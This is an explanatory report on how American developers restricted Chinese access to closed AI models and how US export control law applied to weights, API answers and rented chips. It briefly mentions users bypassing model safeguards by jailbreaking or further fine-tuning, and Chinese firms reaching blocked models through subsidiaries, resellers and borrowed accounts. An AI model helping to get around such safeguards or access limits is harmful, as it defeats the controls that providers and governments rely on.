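# Chinese access to closed American AI models and government limits on their export

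## What it means to export a closed AI model

The developer of a closed AI model keeps it on its own servers and sells access as a service. Customers send text and get text back, but never hold the model itself. Most frontier models (those among the most capable at a given time) from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are closed. Customers in most countries can buy access, but the companies' own rules exclude customers in China, which has never been on their lists of served countries.

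Until 2024, almost no government rule backed that exclusion. Since then, the US government has tried more than once to decide who abroad may use these models, using export control law that was developed for physical goods, blueprints and software. The main question here is whether a government should make that decision. A second question is whether governments' long inaction is evidence about their ability to control who uses the models.

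### One request, there and back

When a programmer in Nairobi uses an app to ask an American model to find a bug in her code, the app puts her question into a structured request. According to DZone, a site for software developers, the request names the model, sets a maximum length for the answer, and includes the app maker's standing instructions and the earlier messages of the conversation. The app has to resend those messages every time because the model has no memory between calls. The encrypted request then goes to the model developer's API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and receives answers. Her login credentials go with it so that the provider can tie the request to an account, according to ByteByteGo's walkthrough of a ChatGPT message.

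On the American side, three layers handle the request, according to the DeepLearning.AI course *Inference & Memory Fundamentals*. The top layer is the weights, a file of billions of learned numbers. Below it, server software loads the file and manages incoming requests. At the bottom, a chip, typically a GPU, does the arithmetic. The model produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the server sends each token as soon as it is ready, which is why words appear one after another on the programmer's screen, as Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* points out. Engineers call this process inference, and IBM's *What is LLM inference?* includes in its definition that the process does not update the weights.

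The user sent text and some account data across the border and received text back. The weights, the server software and the chip stayed where they were. If she cancels her subscription, she keeps a few hundred words and a repaired program but has no way to run the model.

The text a model returns can still be very valuable. It may be working code or a list of security flaws in someone else's code, and one customer can collect answers to a million questions.

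### Three things a foreign customer can obtain

A foreign customer might buy a model's answers, get a copy of its weights, or rent computing power. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer. A customer who rents computing power uses chips in somebody else's data center, over a network, to run or train a model of its own choosing. The three differ mostly in what the provider can do after the sale. A fourth row in the table covers the open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run.

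| What the customer obtains | What the provider still sees | What it can limit | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a closed model | Requests, answers, the account, the means of payment, the apparent location | Who signs up, how much they ask, which requests the model refuses | All future answers, within hours |
| Rented computing power | The account, the bill, how many chips run and for how long; usually not the content of the work | Who rents, how many chips, for how long | The chips, but not a model that the customer trained on them and copied out |
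| A private copy of the weights | What a contract obliges the customer to report | Uses, on paper | Nothing, if the customer refuses to delete the file |
| A downloaded open-weight model | Little beyond the number of downloads | Uses, on paper | Nothing |

The arrangement in the first row gives a seller unusual power over its customers. When OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for its API, it could already review customers' applications before they went live and monitor for misuse. It also blocks users whose payment method comes from a country not on its list, according to OpenAI's help pages. Anthropic went further with Fable 5, a 2026 model, and required that it keep customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A seller can also withdraw access quickly.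 In the same statement, Anthropic announced on the day it received the government's order that it was switching off two models for all customers.

However, the account, payment card and network address that a provider sees do not prove who is typing or for whom. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledges that firms from regions the company does not serve, including China, kept reaching its models, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. A provider also cannot recall an answer it has already delivered.

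Exporting a model's weights means losing almost all control over it. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, concluded that developers who publish weights can no longer control or monitor their users. They can't revoke access, and removing the file from a platform such as Hugging Face achieves little once people have copies they can share. The French company Mistral AI released the weights of its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, treats the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove and the spread of the risks across borders as irreversible.

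Anyone who holds a copy of a closed model's weights can turn it into an open-weight model by uploading them. This risk remains even if the developer sells a private copy to only one customer under contract, because the customer could break the contract, or a thief who never signed it could publish the weights. Someone can therefore consistently accept selling a model's answers abroad while favoring strict limits on exporting its weights.

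Closed models are not necessarily safe, because users can bypass their safeguards too. Some do it with prompts, a practice known as jailbreaking, and some weaken the safeguards by training the model further through the API. NTIA acknowledges both problems but finds that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards.

Rented computing power is an odd case because the American provider may supply no model. A company in Shanghai can rent chips in a data center outside China, load an open-weight model onto them and never deal with OpenAI or Anthropic. Lawyers and officials use the term "remote access" when someone uses a chip or a model over a network while it stays where it is. American policy has usually targeted the chips themselves. A mid-2026 article by the law firm HSF Kramer describes earlier export controls in this field as focused on semiconductors, advanced computing hardware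 and access to computing resources. The provider can end the lease at any time, but a customer that has used the chips to train a model keeps the weights, and the provider has no more control over them than Mistral has over downloaded copies of Mixtral.

### The vocabulary of export control

An export control is a rule that requires a government license before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. Whether a shipment needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what for. A pump might need no license when sold to a brewery, for example, but require one if the buyer makes chemical weapons.

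A company can export technology without sending it abroad. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, which defines the term for the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* gives the example of an engineer who passes infrared camera technology to a Chinese national in the United States, which the law may treat as if it had happened in China. An AI company can therefore export controlled technology by sharing it with a foreign employee in its San Francisco office. The rule does not apply to people who have become American citizens or permanent residents, as BIS's *Deemed exports* notes.

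The Entity List is the government's published list of foreign companies, institutes and persons that may not receive items under the EAR without a license. Each entry specifies the scope of the requirement. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, revised November 2025), the list began in 1997 with parties that might divert goods to programs for weapons of mass destruction. BIS later widened the grounds to activities contrary to national security or foreign policy, and it most commonly reviews license applications with a presumption of denial. According to the FAQs, an American shop does not break the EAR merely by selling a product to a listed company's employee who is visiting the United States, but an American engineer who shows him controlled source code may need a license, because that is a deemed export.

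BIS uses an is-informed letter to tell one company that it needs a license for certain transactions, without issuing a general rule. Unlike the Entity List, which is public, the letter goes only to that company, and a competitor that gets no letter has no new duty. BIS (2024), in guidance to industry, explains that it sets out in each letter which items or activities the requirement covers, how it will judge applications and how to apply. A company that ignores the letter faces the same penalties as one that breaks any other license requirement. BIS can send these letters quickly and has used them to act ahead of its own rulemaking. In 2022 it wrote to chip companies before it published its October 7 rule on chip exports to China, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) recounts.

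Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. It weakens the division between exporting answers and exporting weights, because a customer who never obtains a model's weights can still use its answers to improve their own model. Anthropic gave distillation as one of its reasons for barring Chinese-controlled companies in 2025. How much of a model's ability can be transferred this way is a disputed empirical question.

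Diffusion, a broader term than export, is the spread of an AI capability from its first developer to others through access, copying, theft or independent work. If a laboratory in another country works out the same methods for itself, the capability has spread without any export, and no license requirement could have stopped it.

### Which part is the export?

It is harder to say what is exported when a model answers the request from Nairobi than when a crate of machine parts is shipped abroad. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export is the weights, the act of inference or the capability itself, and observes that a model that replies in real time fits awkwardly into rules for the release of a file or a dataset.

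The choice has large practical consequences. If only weights count, the programmer's question exported nothing, and OpenAI could serve users in any country without an export license. If each answer counts, the company exports constantly and could hardly apply for a license each time. If the capability counts, the export happens when the company opens the account, whatever the customer later asks. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* similarly treats export controls on weights and limits on API access as separate possible restrictions. Enforcement also differs. A rule on weights has to stop a file from leaving, and a single failure cannot be undone. A rule on access requires the provider to check continually who is using the model, but it can survive many failures because the provider can close an account when it discovers one.

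Companies already run this kind of check by country. A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* has 188 entries, including Afghanistan, South Sudan and Taiwan but not China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran or North Korea. OpenAI publishes no separate list of excluded places, so readers have to infer exclusions from missing names. Anthropic's terms also forbid use in China, because of what the company calls legal, regulatory and security risks.

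A country's absence from such a list doesn't determine whether people there can use the models. China had never been on OpenAI's list, but the company only began to block API traffic from there in July 2024. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* reported that developers in China had been using the API anyway, that China itself had long blocked the ChatGPT app, and that neither the American nor the Chinese government had forced OpenAI to act. Whether a programmer in Shenzhen could use an OpenAI model thus had four different answers, depending on whether the question was about the company's terms, American law, Chinese law or actual use. Much of the imprecise discussion of Chinese "access" comes from conflating these.

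The same episode bears on whether governments can control closed models. The years before 2024 don't prove that internet services are beyond government control, because governments had not tried to restrict these models. Throughout that time, companies refused service to whole countries with tools that a government could order them to use. But some Chinese developers got through anyway, and a government rule would at first have the same gaps because it would depend on the same companies and the same imperfect checks.

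## Why American developers sold closed models to most of the world but not to China, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for spam and fake news. AI researchers normally published their models, and the decision started an argument on Twitter and Reddit. The Gradient's *OpenAI* called for the model's release. OpenAI released larger versions in stages over several months and watched for misuse after each one. It then published the full weights because, as it later told NTIA, it had seen no significant misuse. After that, anyone could download GPT-2, including people in China.

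OpenAI instead kept the weights of GPT-3, a far more capable model with 175 billion parameters, private. In June 2020 it offered access through an API, at first as a free two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Developers had to join a waiting list until November 2021, when OpenAI opened the API to anyone in a "supported country". ChatGPT, a free chat service, followed in November 2022. OpenAI released an API for ChatGPT in early March 2023 and GPT-4 two weeks later, as TMTPost's *Besieging ChatGPT* recounts. That same month Anthropic launched Claude, and Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the United States and Britain. By the end of 2023 most leading American developers kept the weights of their best models private and sold access to the models. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models,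 was the main exception.

### Why they sold so widely

When OpenAI launched its API, it gave three reasons for selling access to its models instead of releasing them. Sales would help pay for its research. The models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used a released copy, while a small business could afford to pay for access through the API. OpenAI also thought it safer to widen access gradually and keep the power to withdraw it, because nobody could predict what customers would build.

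The evidence supports the financial reason well. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, puts the total computing cost of developing GPT-3 at about $49 million, with a 90% interval from $15 million to $130 million. After that, each further answer was cheap to produce. Cottier calculates that 150 million English words cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's API, while someone running BLOOM, a free model of similar size, could generate as many in a day for $240 of computing. The $240 leaves out staff, and OpenAI's own running costs may have differed. Even so, a gap of more than sixteen to one suggests that an extra customer was worth having in any country. By March 2021 OpenAI was claiming tens of thousands of developers and more than 300 applications, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*.

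Money does not explain why OpenAI maintained a waiting list of developers for 17 months. It asked applicants how open-ended their product was, who would use it and how they planned to deal with misuse. It worried most about products that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject, and it preferred those with a human in the loop or limits on length and topic. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) took the end of the waiting list as a sign that OpenAI now thought the model was safe enough and that it could monitor users well enough. A seller has an interest in calling its product safe, but OpenAI's conduct fits its explanation, since it opened the API more widely after adding a content filter and models that followed instructions better.

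OpenAI also worried about fairly modest harms. In 2020 it said it would cut off customers for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns). The content rules it published in November 2021 also covered adult material, political campaigning and malware. Apart from malware and disinformation, these are more matters of content moderation than of national defense. Neither list includes helping a rival state's army or AI industry.

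The cost of checking identities must have mattered, though OpenAI did not mention it. A company can interview a few hundred applicants, but it can hardly investigate everyone who wants to try a free chatbot. OpenAI asked new ChatGPT users for a phone number and refused numbers from unsupported countries, according to *OpenAI claims the AI, ChatGPT, is meant to benefit all humanity* (Chabuka, 2023). That check costs almost nothing, but it shows only roughly where a phone contract comes from.

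Apart from sanctions on a few countries, American law imposed no general duty on developers to screen these customers or obtain licenses to sell to them. This helps explain why the companies could sell so freely, but not why they refused to sell in China, where they had the same legal freedom and the revenue argument was, if anything, stronger.

### Structured access

The governance researcher Toby Shevlane made a general argument for this practice in his 2022 paper "Structured access". A developer who publishes a model makes every use of it possible, good or bad. Shevlane proposed that developers instead keep powerful systems and let people interact with them at arm's length, to allow safe uses while preventing dangerous ones. The developer must then restrict what users can do and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. A cloud service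 does both better than software running on the user's own machine.

The approach also lets a developer give a university auditor more access than it gives the public, and change either's access later. But it leaves a private company to decide whom to trust. Critics of the GPT-2 decision had already objected to this, and the objection gets stronger as the models become more useful.

Rivals can still learn from a published research paper when the developer keeps the model itself closed. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) quotes earlier work by Shevlane on this weakness in OpenAI's strategy. OpenAI had assumed that the models were the hardest thing for bad actors to recreate, because training them took so much computing power. Some risk-conscious researchers thought the GPT-3 paper was more dangerous to release than the model, because it showed that a very large model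 trained with enough data and computing power gains impressive abilities. A rival laboratory could learn that without opening an account. OpenAI did delay publishing the paper, by months according to a senior member who spoke to Shevlane, and by four months according to an estimate from Rethink Priorities.

Some Chinese developers adopted similar controls. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, studied 26 large models from China and in January 2023 applied for access to those open to outsiders. Two models, Yuan 1.0 from the server maker Inspur and GLM-130B from Tsinghua University and its partners, required applicants to describe their background and intended use. Baidu's platform and one run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-sponsored laboratory, did not screen applicants this way.

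These arguments for structured access are reasons to look at what each customer does, whatever their nationality, since a dangerous customer may live in the United States. The companies also used a country list, which is a much cruder tool.

### Who was missing from the lists

In January 2023 Chabuka, writing for a Zimbabwean technology site, listed 45 countries and territories that OpenAI did not serve. OpenAI's coverage left out mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, but not Taiwan. It also left out Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria, as well as Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Vietnam, Ukraine, Paraguay and Andorra. Chabuka's list seems to have been made by subtracting OpenAI's list from an old official register, because it includes uninhabited Heard Island and calls Libya the "Libyan Arab Jamahiriya", a name the country dropped in 2011.

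VPNCentral's *How to Fix "OpenAI Services Are Not Available In Your Country" Error* puts the number of countries and territories that OpenAI served at 161. This figure is only a rough guide, because the page is undated, promotes software for getting around regional blocks, and gives the number of United Nations members as 183 (it is 193).

The other companies' lists of countries varied. Google extended Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023, but not to mainland China, Hong Kong or any member of the European Union. It added the EU in July, after a privacy regulator had raised questions. Anthropic opened its Claude chat service in the United States and Britain that July and in 95 countries in October, but not in China. A country could be missing from a list for many reasons, so its absence did not show that the company considered it a security threat.

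Many of the places that lacked access in 2023 gained it later. Of the first eight names on Chabuka's alphabetical list, seven (Afghanistan, Albania, Algeria, Andorra, Angola, Azerbaijan and Bahrain) appear on the list of supported countries that OpenAI published in 2026, and only Belarus is still missing. China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea also remained excluded.

### Why China was missing

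OpenAI gave no public reason specific to China in these years. Its page listing supported countries said that the company valued geographic diversity and was working to offer "safe access" in more places, but it did not explain why Andorra, for example, was left out. For a while customers had little other information. Someone asked ChatGPT to explain, and Chabuka reprints its answer, a list of possible legal, technical and business reasons, but a chatbot's output is not evidence of its maker's motives.

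Sanctions explain part of the list. The United States had broad embargoes on Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and the Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI left out all of Ukraine because it could not block Crimea separately. The article is unreliable elsewhere, since it lists the same seven countries both as having banned ChatGPT and as banned by OpenAI, but this explanation is plausible. If so, OpenAI was willing to turn away a whole friendly country to avoid a legal risk in one region. But China was under no such embargo, and American companies sold it a great deal of software.

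A slow rollout is a good explanation for Albania's exclusion but not for China's, since China had more internet users than any other country and would normally be one of the first markets a company planned to enter.

Chinese law is a more likely reason for excluding China. A foreign company that wants to run an online service in mainland China needs local licenses, usually a local partner, and a way to keep banned political content out of its answers. OpenAI's models could produce a paragraph about the Tiananmen killings on request. A company that expected Beijing to block its service gave up little revenue by leaving China off its list of supported countries. Google had already moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong in 2010 after a dispute over censorship and hacking.

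Yet the companies also excluded Hong Kong and Macau, which the mainland's internet filter did not cover. This suggests that they also worried about something on the American side. They may have feared that users in Hong Kong would pass access on to the mainland, or noticed that Washington had stopped treating the city as a separate destination for export licenses in 2020. In 2025 Anthropic cited legal, regulatory and security risks, but by then relations had worsened and the models had improved, so its statement may not explain a decision made in 2021 or 2023.

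The most likely explanation is that serving China looked legally awkward in both the United States and China and commercially doubtful, so a cautious company had little reason to try. There is no good evidence from before 2024 that OpenAI excluded China mainly to slow Chinese AI. Its stated worries about misuse would have applied equally to customers in India or Brazil, whom it served.

### Beijing's own barriers

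China's government did not want ChatGPT either. Jiang's *ChatGPT in China*, written as the chatbot became a worldwide success, describes the authorities as "apparently trying to block access". "Apparently" is appropriate because the government rarely announces which foreign sites it blocks.

In February 2023 Nikkei Asia reported that Chinese regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group, which run the country's two dominant payment apps, not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, either directly or through third parties. Tencent had already suspended several outside services that claimed to give its users access to the chatbot. Companies also had to report to the authorities before launching similar products of their own. The report is credible, but Nikkei relied on unnamed sources and no regulator published the order. The reported order restricted distribution through these platforms and did not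 cover programmers who reached OpenAI's API from their own computers.

Seven Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and the rules took effect on August 15. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must uphold "core socialist values", and if its service could sway public opinion, it must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies block it. The Measures do not cover companies and research institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the public.

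Under that exemption, the Measures did not apply to a Shanghai company that used GPT-4 internally to translate contracts, although the company might still be breaking OpenAI's terms and other Chinese rules on data leaving the country. To put GPT-4 into a consumer app, the same company would have had to go through an approval process that no American model had passed.

The barriers benefited Chinese technology companies. Jiang describes Baidu, Alibaba, iFlytek and NetEase hurrying to announce their own chatbots in a market that neither OpenAI nor the Chinese government wanted OpenAI to enter.

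### What people in China could still reach

Microsoft offered the most respectable route. It had invested in OpenAI, and in January 2023 it made OpenAI's models generally available to business customers on its own cloud, Azure. Microsoft set its own terms, required customers to apply and did not use OpenAI's country list. When OpenAI began to block traffic from China in 2024, Microsoft said its own offer to Chinese customers, who used models running in data centers outside the mainland, had not changed. Some Chinese businesses could therefore buy OpenAI's models legitimately from Microsoft while OpenAI itself refused to sell to them. Individuals and small startups were less likely to qualify.

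Others used OpenAI's API without permission until the July 2024 block. In *API geo blocked in particular countries?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user with a Hong Kong address reports that the free website was blocked while the API worked. The API later stopped working for a time, and he had switched to Azure by the time it came back. The post is undated, but he mentions a model that appeared in May 2023, so he wrote it then or later. One person's experience in Hong Kong is weak evidence about the mainland, but it fits the reports from there.

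Unofficial access also came through resellers and borrowed accounts, but it was less reliable than a contract, and a customer could lose it overnight. That risk was acceptable to a student who wanted help with an essay but not to a bank planning to build its customer service on the model, so the country list probably hindered serious commercial use much more than experiments.

### What access to GPT-3 contributed to Chinese models

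Chinese laboratories built models in GPT-3's class despite China's exclusion. The dates and hardware below come from Ding and Xiao, except those for GPT-3, which come from Rethink Priorities.

| Model | Published | Main developers | Parameters | Chips used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | Nvidia V100 |
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | Huawei, Peng Cheng Lab and others | 207 billion | 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910 |
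| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | Inspur | 245 billion | 2,128 GPUs of unstated make |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | 260 billion | Nvidia V100 and Huawei Ascend 910 |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | Tsinghua University, Zhipu AI, BAAI | 130 billion | 96 Nvidia A100 |

Parameter counts can mislead. Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α early, after using about a fifth of the computing that went into GPT-3, but Inspur reported using 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days for Yuan 1.0, against 3,650 for GPT-3. A petaFLOP/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day. Cottier counts Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan as GPT-3-like, based on their design and the computing used to train them. Both came out before May 2022, when Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3. By that measure, two Chinese companies without official access to GPT-3 produced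 similar models before Meta, which could use it.

Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3, and interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts. He concludes that the main obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by finding engineers who could keep a large training run from failing. An API account provides neither the computing power nor the engineers. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest help, followed by computing power donated by sponsors, and then free software for training large models. China's state-backed laboratories provided some of that sponsorship. Peng Cheng Lab, which has provincial government support, supplied computing power for ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

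OpenAI had also published a lot of information that developers could use without access to the model. The GPT-3 paper gave the hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training begins. Cottier estimates that knowing all of them saves about 8% of the computing needed to replicate such a model, with a 90% interval from 1% to 20%.

The API did contribute indirectly. According to Cottier, excitement about GPT-3 surged some time after the paper appeared, once people with access began to show on Twitter what the model could do. Researchers in Beijing could learn from those demonstrations without an API account. It is hard to say how much the excitement influenced other laboratories. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work at Google and DeepMind by six months, but his interval runs from one to 18 months, and he can't separate the effect of the demonstrations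 from that of the paper or of inside knowledge. He makes no such estimate for Chinese laboratories.

His study supports keeping weights closed far more than it supports country lists. He attributes the slow spread of GPT-3-like models to the combination of very expensive training and unpublished weights. If OpenAI had released the weights in 2020, Baidu could have skipped the training run, which it could not have done by buying the model's answers.

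This may not hold for later models. Cottier did most of his research between April and August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. He excluded espionage and leaks, and the four ways of spreading that he examined (open publication, replication, incremental research and independent discovery) do not include distillation. A laboratory in 2021 mainly needed to turn huge amounts of ordinary text into a working model, and GPT-3's answers were of limited use for that. By 2023 developers also wanted their models to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and a few hundred thousand good answers from a stronger model could be valuable training material. Access may therefore have mattered more after ChatGPT than for any of the models in the table.

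The refusal to sell affected at least how people in China talked about AI. Ding and Xiao found anxiety that the country was being shut out of a technological revolution. In an official video from 2021, an expert from BAAI warned that API restrictions could become a "technological blockade" if language models turned into a strategic resource. He compared their development to an arms race and argued that BAAI had a duty to release its own models. Such talk also helps a laboratory raise money, and BAAI had begun its large-model program anyway. But Chinese researchers were already discussing OpenAI's country list as a matter of national strategy while OpenAI still described it as a list of places it had yet to reach.

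## What governments had and had not restricted by the end of 2023

If OpenAI had added China to its list of supported countries in December 2023, it would not have needed a US government license to serve ordinary customers there. By then the US government had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and President Biden had ordered developers to report on their largest models, but neither measure limited the sale of a model's answers. The lack of a license requirement follows from how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define an export, and from three letters about cloud computing that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote between 2009 and 2014, before anyone sold access to a large language model.

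### The export test

To find out whether the EAR require a license, an exporter has to establish whether there is an item that the regulations cover, whether someone has already published it, and whether anyone exports or releases it. The exporter then has to identify the recipient, destination and purpose, and check whether that combination requires a license.

The EAR cover physical goods, software and "technology". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the statute, which defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product or program. A file of weights fits these categories awkwardly, since a lawyer could class it as part of the software or as information needed to run it, but either classification would make the weights an item. The regulations' definition of technology contains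 the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording back to at least 1996, long before today's AI models existed.

The EAR does not cover most software and information that the public can freely obtain. GPT-2's weights therefore stopped being subject to it when OpenAI published them in 2019. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights secret, so they were still covered.

An export occurs when someone sends an item out of the country, and a release occurs when a foreign person learns technology or source code by inspecting something. In a column on rented chips, the consultancy TIMEWELL explains that the definition of release covers showing someone how a chip works, but not letting them run computations on it. The same reasoning applies to a closed model, because its customers never see the weights.

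Whether an export needs a license depends first on BIS's Commerce Control List, which gives each listed item an ECCN, a code that identifies which controls apply. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99. They usually need no license unless they are going to an embargoed country or a restricted party, or are intended for a forbidden use. At the end of 2023, no ECCN specifically listed large language model weights. BIS had added one narrow AI entry in January 2020, for certain software that trains neural networks to recognize objects in satellite and aerial images.

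| Question | Closed weights sent to a company in Shanghai | An API answer sent to the same company |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an item? | Very probably, as software or technology | The model is probably one, but the customer gets only text |
| Has someone published it? | No | Not the model; often the information in the answer |
| Does anyone export or release it? | Yes, the file leaves the country | Not the model, on BIS's reading |
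| Does the recipient matter? | Yes, for example if the company is on the Entity List | Only under a few rules on services, such as help with weapons |
| Did an ordinary sale need a license at the end of 2023? | No, because no ECCN covered the weights | No, because the company exported no item |

The company in Shanghai could therefore have received either the weights or API access without a license, but for different reasons. If the customer had been Huawei, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2019, sending the weights would have required a license even without an ECCN for them, because Huawei's listing covers everything subject to the EAR. Answering Huawei's API requests would not have required one if the answers contained no controlled technology.

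The government would also have needed different tools to restrict model weights and models' answers. It could control weights by adding an entry to its export control list, as it did in January 2025 with ECCN 4E091, part of the package described in Mondaq's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. It would have needed a new interpretation of "export" or a rule on services to restrict the answers.

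A model's answer can be an export. Suppose an engineer in Shanghai asks how to coat a jet engine blade, and the model describes an unpublished process that the EAR control. The developer would then have sent controlled technology to China. This should be rare, since models learn mostly from public text, but a model might reproduce a confidential document from its training data or work out the process itself. BIS had given developers no guidance on who would be responsible.

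### Three letters about cloud computing

BIS issues an advisory opinion when someone describes a transaction and asks how the rules apply to it. It issued its first one on cloud computing on January 13, 2009, to a company whose name it withheld (BIS, 2009). The company had described businesses that let customers store data or run programs over the internet on large groups of connected computers. The customers supplied the data, and the provider couldn't see which application they were running. Customers had to download some software to connect, but it was generally open source.

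BIS replied that the EAR did not apply to the sale of computing capacity, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The regulations would apply to anything controlled that the provider sent with the service. For example, a provider that gave a foreign customer its own unpublished program or a private user manual would be exporting that program or manual.

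The company had also asked who the exporter was when a foreign customer took results out of the cloud. Under the EAR, the exporter is a person in the United States who controls the shipment on behalf of a party that gets the main benefit from it. BIS reasoned that the customer got the benefit, so the provider wasn't the exporter. But a customer in Shanghai couldn't be the exporter either, because the exporter had to be in the United States, so by that reasoning the export had no exporter.

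Lawyers generally read the opinion as putting the burden on the customer, but that reading fits American customers best. In *The export control implications of cloud computing*, López-Casero (2011) imagines an American company that puts controlled technical data on an American cloud, from which someone in India downloads it. She expects the government would hold that company responsible.

BIS made an exception for weapons under Section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts what Americans may do for others even if they export nothing. BIS told the company that a cloud provider would need a license if it knew its service would directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries, including China. A provider would count as knowing this if it was aware that it was highly probable. However, providers had no general duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

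BIS also addressed a license exception that let companies ship powerful computers abroad on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even remotely. So in 2009 American export rules already restricted remote use, as a condition on exported hardware. BIS decided that the condition did not apply to clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using, because it would be impractical there. It did not claim that it lacked the power to restrict remote use.

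The second opinion, from January 2011, was about a cloud provider's foreign technicians, who might see controlled files that customers had uploaded. BIS concluded that the provider needed no deemed export license, because it was not the exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that someone can make a deemed export without being an exporter in the ordinary sense.

Braverman and Wong (2013), in *Cloud Computing*, point out that BIS never decided who was responsible for disclosure to the technician. If the provider was not responsible, only the customer could be, since the technician could not export to himself, but customers typically did not know the technician's nationality. BIS also did not address disclosures to the provider's other foreign employees. The opinion would have been little help to an AI developer that let a Chinese engineer open its model weights,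 because the weights belong to the developer, not to a customer.

The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), comes closest to the sale of model access. It concerned online stores whose customers used a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. BIS concluded that the software is not exported, because a foreign customer sends in data and gets processed data back. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* calls this view literalist, arguing that a foreign user running Adobe Photoshop on a server could do exactly what he would do with an installed copy, apart from a slight delay on a poor connection.

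The questioner had also asked about certain encryption programs that companies could not freely export to governments outside a list of mostly close allies. BIS found no basis for requiring a license if those governments used the programs on a server in the United States. An agency of such a government could therefore have full use of a program without a license, although sending it a copy might have required one. Using an AI model through an API differs from receiving its weights in nearly the same way.

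But BIS added that "there may be export of technology" in such a case, and did not explain when. It is therefore unclear how the guidance applies to language models, because BIS had described a program that processed the customer's own data, and a model's answer can contain knowledge that the customer never supplied. The 2009 opinion applies even less clearly, because it concerned a provider that rented out capacity and could not see what customers did with it. OpenAI supplies the model and can read the requests.

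BIS had warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations, and a division director rather than the agency's head signed that opinion and the one from 2014. BIS's *Advisory Opinions*, a published selection, lists the three opinions on cloud computing but none on language models. The industry still relied on the cloud opinions. In January 2024 CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, told BIS that it understood the agency to treat cloud access as a service outside most of the EAR (CSET 2024). BIS departed from this reading in 2026, first for two Anthropic models and then for rented chips.

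### Services and sanctions

American sanctions, which the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers, can cover services directly. The rules on Iran forbid Americans to supply goods, technology or services to the country without authorization, and the rules on North Korea and Cuba are similarly broad. A San Francisco company whose model answers requests from a customer in Tehran is supplying a service to Iran, regardless of whether the answer is an item or the weights have left California.

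BIS had reminded the company of this in its 2009 opinion. López-Casero thought OFAC would probably object to cloud services for embargoed countries whether or not BIS considered the provider an exporter, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2012) gave its clients similar advice. The bans had exceptions. For example, the Treasury allowed some communication services for people in Iran, and in 2022 it extended the permission to more of the cloud services that support those communication services.

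China was under no such program. OFAC had blocked some Chinese people and companies individually, and American developers could not serve them. A separate Treasury list restricted investment in the securities of companies linked to China's military but did not prohibit selling them software. Ordinary Chinese businesses were in neither group.

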